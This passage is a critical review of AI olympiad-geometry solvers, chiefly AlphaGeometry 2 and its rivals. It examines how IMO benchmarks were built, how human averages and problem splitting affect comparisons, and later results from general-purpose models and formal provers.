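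The comparison with AlphaGeometry 1 is less reliable. To fit the time limit on one machine, Duan and colleagues ran it with a beam of 16 instead of 512, and it still used its slow engine. Zhu and colleagues report a score of only 112 for AlphaGeometry 1 on almost the same problems, so the result depends heavily on the setup. Duan and colleagues did not test AlphaGeometry 2, whose language models DeepMind has not released.

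DeepMind released AlphaGeometry 2's engine, and Zhu and colleagues combined it with their own version of HAGeo's heuristics. This combination solved 25 of the 30 problems in IMO-AG-30. With DeepMind's language models, a single search tree solves 28 and the full system solves all 30. So on this set, the models solve three to five more problems than heuristics do with the same engine. Nobody has published a score for the full system on the set of 409, so it is unknown whether the models add more on harder problems.

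Results from Zhu and colleagues' own system suggest that the language model's advantage over heuristics could be small on the harder problems too. Their engine solved 270 of these problems with heuristics and also 270 with a language model trained only on text. Adding pictures raised the language model's score to 278. The two kinds of search had different budgets, so the scores are only roughly comparable.

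A language model may be more useful if it does more than propose points. Zhao and colleagues built InternGeometry, in which a general-purpose model with 32 billion parameters works with an engine for up to 200 steps. At each step, the model can add a point or propose an intermediate claim for the engine to prove, and it receives the result before continuing. After training on only 13,000 geometry examples, InternGeometry solved 44 of the 50 problems in IMO-AG-50, with up to 256 attempts per problem. It solved 35 when it could add points but not propose intermediate claims.

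## Testing the claim of gold-medalist performance

### The 2024 olympiad

In July 2024, Google DeepMind ran AlphaGeometry 2 and AlphaProof on that year's IMO problems. Timothy Gowers, a Fields Medal winner and former IMO gold medalist, and Joseph Myers, who chaired the committee that selected the problems, marked the solutions by the contest's rules.

AlphaGeometry 2 solved Problem 4, the only geometry problem, 19 seconds after receiving a hand-made formal version of it, and earned all seven points. AlphaProof earned another 21 by solving both algebra problems and the number theory problem. These included the hardest problem of the contest, which only five contestants solved. Neither system solved the two combinatorics problems. According to Google DeepMind, the total of 28 was at the top of the silver range. Gold began at 29, which 58 of the 609 contestants reached.

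The joint system exceeded the contest's time limit. Contestants get four and a half hours for three problems, but *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* reports that AlphaProof needed two to three days for each of its solutions. AlphaGeometry 2 was easily fast enough, but it solved only Problem 4, which was fairly easy. Problems 1 and 4 are usually the easiest of their days, and Duan and colleagues list this one at 2.5 on their difficulty scale from 1 to 7.

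### From 45 problems to 50

The claim of gold-medalist performance therefore rests on the older problems in IMO-AG-50. The IMOs of 2000 to 2024 had 45 geometry problems, and DeepMind split five of them in two. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Seed-Prover*, a paper on rival systems from the Chinese company ByteDance, list the five as Problem 2 of 2002, Problem 4 of 2003, Problem 5 of 2004, Problem 1 of 2008 and Problem 4 of 2009. The 2003 problem, for example, was to prove that two lengths are equal if and only if two angle bisectors meet on a certain line, and DeepMind made each direction a separate problem.

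AlphaGeometry 2 solved both halves of all five problems that were split in two, so the splitting raises its score. If each original problem counts once, it solved 37 of 45 (82%) rather than 42 of 50 (84%).

The human averages also need some explanation. Chervonyi and colleagues do not describe how they calculated them, but they reuse the averages that Trinh and colleagues had published for IMO-AG-30, so they presumably used the same method for the larger set. Trinh and colleagues divided each contestant's score on a problem by seven. A contestant with 4 points out of 7 thus "solved" 0.57 of the problem. The average for gold medalists is then

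$$\sum_{\text{problems}} \frac{\text{gold medalists' average score on the problem}}{7}.$$

A program gets 1 for a proof and 0 otherwise. Trinh and colleagues call the comparison only approximate, and some of its flaws favor the contestants while others favor the program. Contestants get credit for incomplete proofs, which raises their average, and they won their medals partly by doing well on these problems. But they had to read the problems in ordinary language and work without a computer, and Chervonyi and colleagues do not report a time limit for their system on this set.

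| Solver | Solved, out of 50 |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's o1 | 0 |
| Gemini thinking model | 0 |
| AlphaGeometry 1's engine alone | 14 |
| AlphaGeometry 2's engine alone | 16 |
| AlphaGeometry 1 | 27 |
| Average bronze medalist | 27.1 |
| Average silver medalist | 33.9 |
| AlphaGeometry 2, one search tree | 38 |
| Average gold medalist | 40.9 |
| AlphaGeometry 2, full system | 42 |

AlphaGeometry 2 solves 1.1 more problems than the average gold medalist, so two more failures would have erased its lead. The lead also depends on running several models and search trees together, since a single tree solves 2.9 fewer problems than the average gold medalist.

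Counting each original problem once would probably shrink the program's lead. Its score would fall by 5, and the human average would fall by the gold medalists' average total on the five split problems (assuming that DeepMind used a contestant's score on the whole problem for both halves). If that total was 4.5 out of 5, the human average would become 36.4 and the program would lead by 0.6. If it was less than 3.9, the gold medalists would be ahead. None of the five was a Problem 3 or 6, which are usually the hardest, so gold medalists probably did well on them and the program would probably keep a small lead.

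The model needs little training to be useful. With a single tree, the model and the engine together solved 27 problems after just 250 training steps, on about 200 million tokens, matching AlphaGeometry 1's total.

### The eight failures

AlphaGeometry 2 could not attempt six of the eight problems it missed, because its language cannot express them. Zhao and colleagues, whose own system failed on the same six, print them in full. Problem 1 of 2001 is to prove that two angles add up to less than 90 degrees, and Problem 1 of 2006 is to prove that one length is at least as large as another. Two others concern *n* circles or *n* points, for any *n*. Of the remaining two, one is about a hexagon and the other about the areas of triangles inside a polygon.

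AlphaGeometry 2 tried but failed to solve Problem 6 from the 2018 and 2023 International Mathematical Olympiads. Chervonyi and colleagues attribute this to techniques that its engine lacks, such as inversion, a transformation that can turn circles into straight lines. A proof without these techniques is possible in principle, but would be longer and need more auxiliary points.

Sorting the 45 original problems by their position in the contest gives a better idea of the system's strengths:

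| Position | Problems | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 4 or 5 | 31 | 29 |
| 3 or 6 (usually hardest) | 14 | 8 |

Four of the six failures in the second row were problems that the language could not express. AlphaGeometry 2 solved eight of the ten hard problems it could attempt. But both failures in the first row were Problem 1s, which a gold medalist is normally expected to solve. The total of 42 therefore does not show how the system's abilities differ from a person's. It is very strong on problems that suit its language but fails on some easier ones.

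### Tuning on the test problems

DeepMind used the same IMO problems to develop the system and to test it. It varied the beam size, search depth and number of samples for a single search tree, and the different settings solved between 19 and 38 of the 50 problems. It also used IMO scores to compare models and tokenizers, and during training it measured how well the models predicted AlphaGeometry's earlier solutions to IMO problems.

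Normally a team tunes a system on one set of problems and reports its score on another, because otherwise some of the score may come from choosing a version that happened to do well on the test. This effect is probably small for the single search tree, whose score stayed at 38 in larger searches. The full system is harder to judge because Chervonyi and colleagues do not explain how they chose its combination of trees and models. That combination solves the last four problems, and without them the system would score below the average gold medalist.

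Memorized solutions are a smaller concern, because the training theorems come from random diagrams. The public mathematics datasets used to train some of the models could include IMO solutions, but those models did no better than the others on IMO problems, so any leaked solutions did not help much. The 2024 and 2025 problems are more reliable tests because they were new when AlphaGeometry 2 solved them, but there are only two.

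### Harder problems from the shortlist

Each year, countries propose problems for the IMO and a committee draws up a shortlist, arranged by topic and roughly by difficulty. DeepMind took 29 geometry problems from the hard end of the shortlists from 2002 to 2022. None had appeared at the IMO, and AlphaGeometry 2's language could express all of them. Translating them into that language produced 30 problems, and the full system solved 20.

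That is 67%, compared with 95% (42 of 44) of the IMO problems that the language can express. The drop is unsurprising, since the problems in this set are hard. It doesn't show that the system is worse than a gold medalist, because there are no IMO scores for these problems.

The ByteDance team objected that DeepMind's selection left out many hard problems, and tested its own program, Seed-Geometry, on a fuller set of 39. Seed-Geometry solved 22, and the team credited AlphaGeometry 2 with 19. This comparison is unfair to AlphaGeometry 2, because DeepMind had published no results for ten of the 39. Seed-Geometry solved at least three of those ten, according to the problem-by-problem results in *Seed-Prover*. It therefore solved at most 19 of the 29 problems with results for both systems, no more than AlphaGeometry 2.

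### What outsiders can check

DeepMind released a Python version of the engine and 27 IMO problems in formal notation, with diagrams and solutions. Outsiders can run the engine on these problems and inspect the proofs, but they cannot rerun the search that found the auxiliary points, because DeepMind has not released the language models or the full search code. DeepMind says the training and search code depend on Google's internal infrastructure.

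At least 15 of the 42 solved problems are missing from the released set. Independent checking would be valuable, given that Duan and colleagues found a faulty proof among AlphaGeometry 1's published solutions. For AlphaGeometry 2, Chervonyi and colleagues report an outside grader's mark only for the 2024 proof.

### Who passed the gold average first

Chervonyi and colleagues write that AlphaGeometry 2 surpassed the average gold medalist "for the first time". Sinha and colleagues had made the same claim for a combination of AlphaGeometry 1 and Wu's method in April 2024, three months before DeepMind announced AlphaGeometry 2. They ran the two methods side by side and counted a problem as solved if either succeeded. Together the methods solved 27 of the 30 problems in IMO-AG-30, where the average for gold medalists is 25.9.

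This lead is also 1.1 problems and just as fragile. Sicca and colleagues note that IMO-AG-30 was made from 27 problems by splitting three of them in two, and one of the two problems that Wu's method added is half of a split problem. Removing AlphaGeometry 1's faulty proof could lower the score to 26, still barely above the average.

DeepMind acknowledges the earlier result in a footnote but points out that it covers only a subset of the IMO problems. The distinction is fair, because IMO-AG-50 counts a problem as a failure if the system cannot express it. AlphaGeometry 2 was the first system reported to pass the gold average on all the geometry problems, although Sinha and colleagues were the first to pass it on the smaller set.

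*Proposing and solving olympiad geometry with guided tree search* (December 2024) introduced another system, TongGeometry, and described its performance on the smaller set, IMO-AG-30, as better than gold-medalist level. TongGeometry solved all 30 problems, as AlphaGeometry 2 does, and solved 28 without its value model, a network that estimates how close an attempt is to a proof. Chervonyi and colleagues give no score for it on IMO-AG-50.

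TongGeometry also generates new problems. The organizers of a 2024 Chinese competition in Beijing selected one of them, and two others reached the shortlist of the US Ersatz Math Olympiad. Unlike AlphaGeometry 2, TongGeometry uses existing human problems to guide how it generates training data, so its results are weaker evidence of what a system can learn from random diagrams alone.

### Later scores on the same problems

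Two systems have since outscored AlphaGeometry 2 on IMO-AG-50. Seed-Geometry, which has a similar design, solved 43 problems in July 2025. ByteDance trained it on 230 million problems generated using statistics from more than 20 years of olympiads. It solved Problem 1 of 2006 and the two Problem 6s that AlphaGeometry 2's search had failed to solve. It missed Problem 5 of 2001 and half of Problem 4 of 2009, both of which AlphaGeometry 2 had solved. Both ask for the size of an angle, which AlphaGeometry 2's algebra can calculate.

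InternGeometry, Zhao and colleagues' system, solved 44 problems in December 2025, including every problem AlphaGeometry 2 had solved plus the two Problem 6s. In the 2018 problem, it reflected one added point across all four sides of a quadrilateral and finished with elementary angle arguments, whereas most human solvers had used inversion, trigonometry or complex numbers. This supports DeepMind's suggestion that such problems can be solved without advanced techniques, although InternGeometry's engine includes a few more theorems.

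InternGeometry was trained on 13,000 examples, 0.004% as many as AlphaGeometry 2. Zhao and colleagues raised the difficulty whenever the model succeeded on more than half of a batch and lowered it otherwise. With the same examples in random order, InternGeometry solved 38 problems instead of 44.

The figure of 13,000 examples understates the resources InternGeometry used. The system started from a general-purpose model that could already reason about mathematics, whereas most of AlphaGeometry 2's models were trained from scratch. About 7,000 of the examples came from problems written by people. InternGeometry can also use the engine up to 51,200 times on one problem across all its attempts, compared with at most 9,248 times for AlphaGeometry 2's best single search tree (the full system runs many trees, so its total is unknown).

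Scores of 42, 43 and 44 are too close to rank the three systems reliably. Together they have solved all but five of the 50 problems, so IMO-AG-50 is no longer a good way to compare the best geometry programs.

### General-purpose models

In the AlphaGeometry 2 paper, OpenAI's o1 and a Gemini thinking model solved none of the 50 problems. This was a strong argument for a specialized system, but only until the 2025 IMO, when Gemini Deep Think and a model from OpenAI each scored 35 of 42 points, enough for gold.

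A year later, dots-note-3.0, a model from the Chinese social media company RedNote, reportedly scored 42 out of 42 at the 2026 IMO (Richard Chen, *RedNote's AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*, 2026). Huawei's system Celia also got a perfect score, according to InternetUA's *Наздогнав людей* (2026), a Ukrainian news report. Only seven of the 666 human contestants did. The same report describes a test by an investor, Deedy Das, in which systems from OpenAI, Anthropic, Axiom Math and Moonshot also scored 42. This is weaker evidence because his test was separate from the official marking.

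These models need no human translator, but a person has to check their written proofs. A computer can check formal proofs, which general-purpose models can now also produce in geometry. In *MechGeo*, Shen, Guo and colleagues (2026) used Claude Opus 4.8 to translate problems into Lean and GPT-5.6-Sol to prove them. They obtained computer-checked proofs of 43 older IMO geometry problems and of Problem 2 from the 2026 IMO. They chose the 43 problems themselves, so the number is not comparable with scores on IMO-AG-50. The models may also have seen solutions to the older problems in training, so the 2026 problem is a better test.

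MechGeo combines the two traditions that AlphaGeometry and Wu's method represent. The model first plans a geometric proof and divides it into smaller claims. It can then translate a claim into polynomials in the coordinates of the points. If the premises are $p_1 = 0, \ldots, p_n = 0$ and the claim is $q = 0$, a computer algebra program looks for polynomials $c_1, \ldots, c_n$ such that

$$q = c_1p_1 + \cdots + c_np_n.$$

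Since every $p_i$ is zero, $q$ must be zero too, and Lean only has to check the identity. Dividing the proof keeps the algebra manageable. For Problem 1 of 2008, it replaced a system of 16 equations in 22 unknowns with eight much smaller systems. In a test with a weaker language model, MechGeo proved 73 of 231 statements with the algebra program and 29 without it.

Translation remained the weak point. MechGeo proved 29 of the 43 older problems using its own translations. For the other 14, it found counterexamples showing that its translations were wrong, and it proved these problems only after experts corrected the translations. In Problem 2 of 2007, for example, the translation allowed a "parallelogram" with all four corners on one line.

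People also miss such errors. Three experts judged 157 of 200 translations faithful, but MechGeo then disproved 22 of those 157. This is a reason for some caution about AlphaGeometry 2's manual translations, although its diagrams rule out many such degenerate figures.
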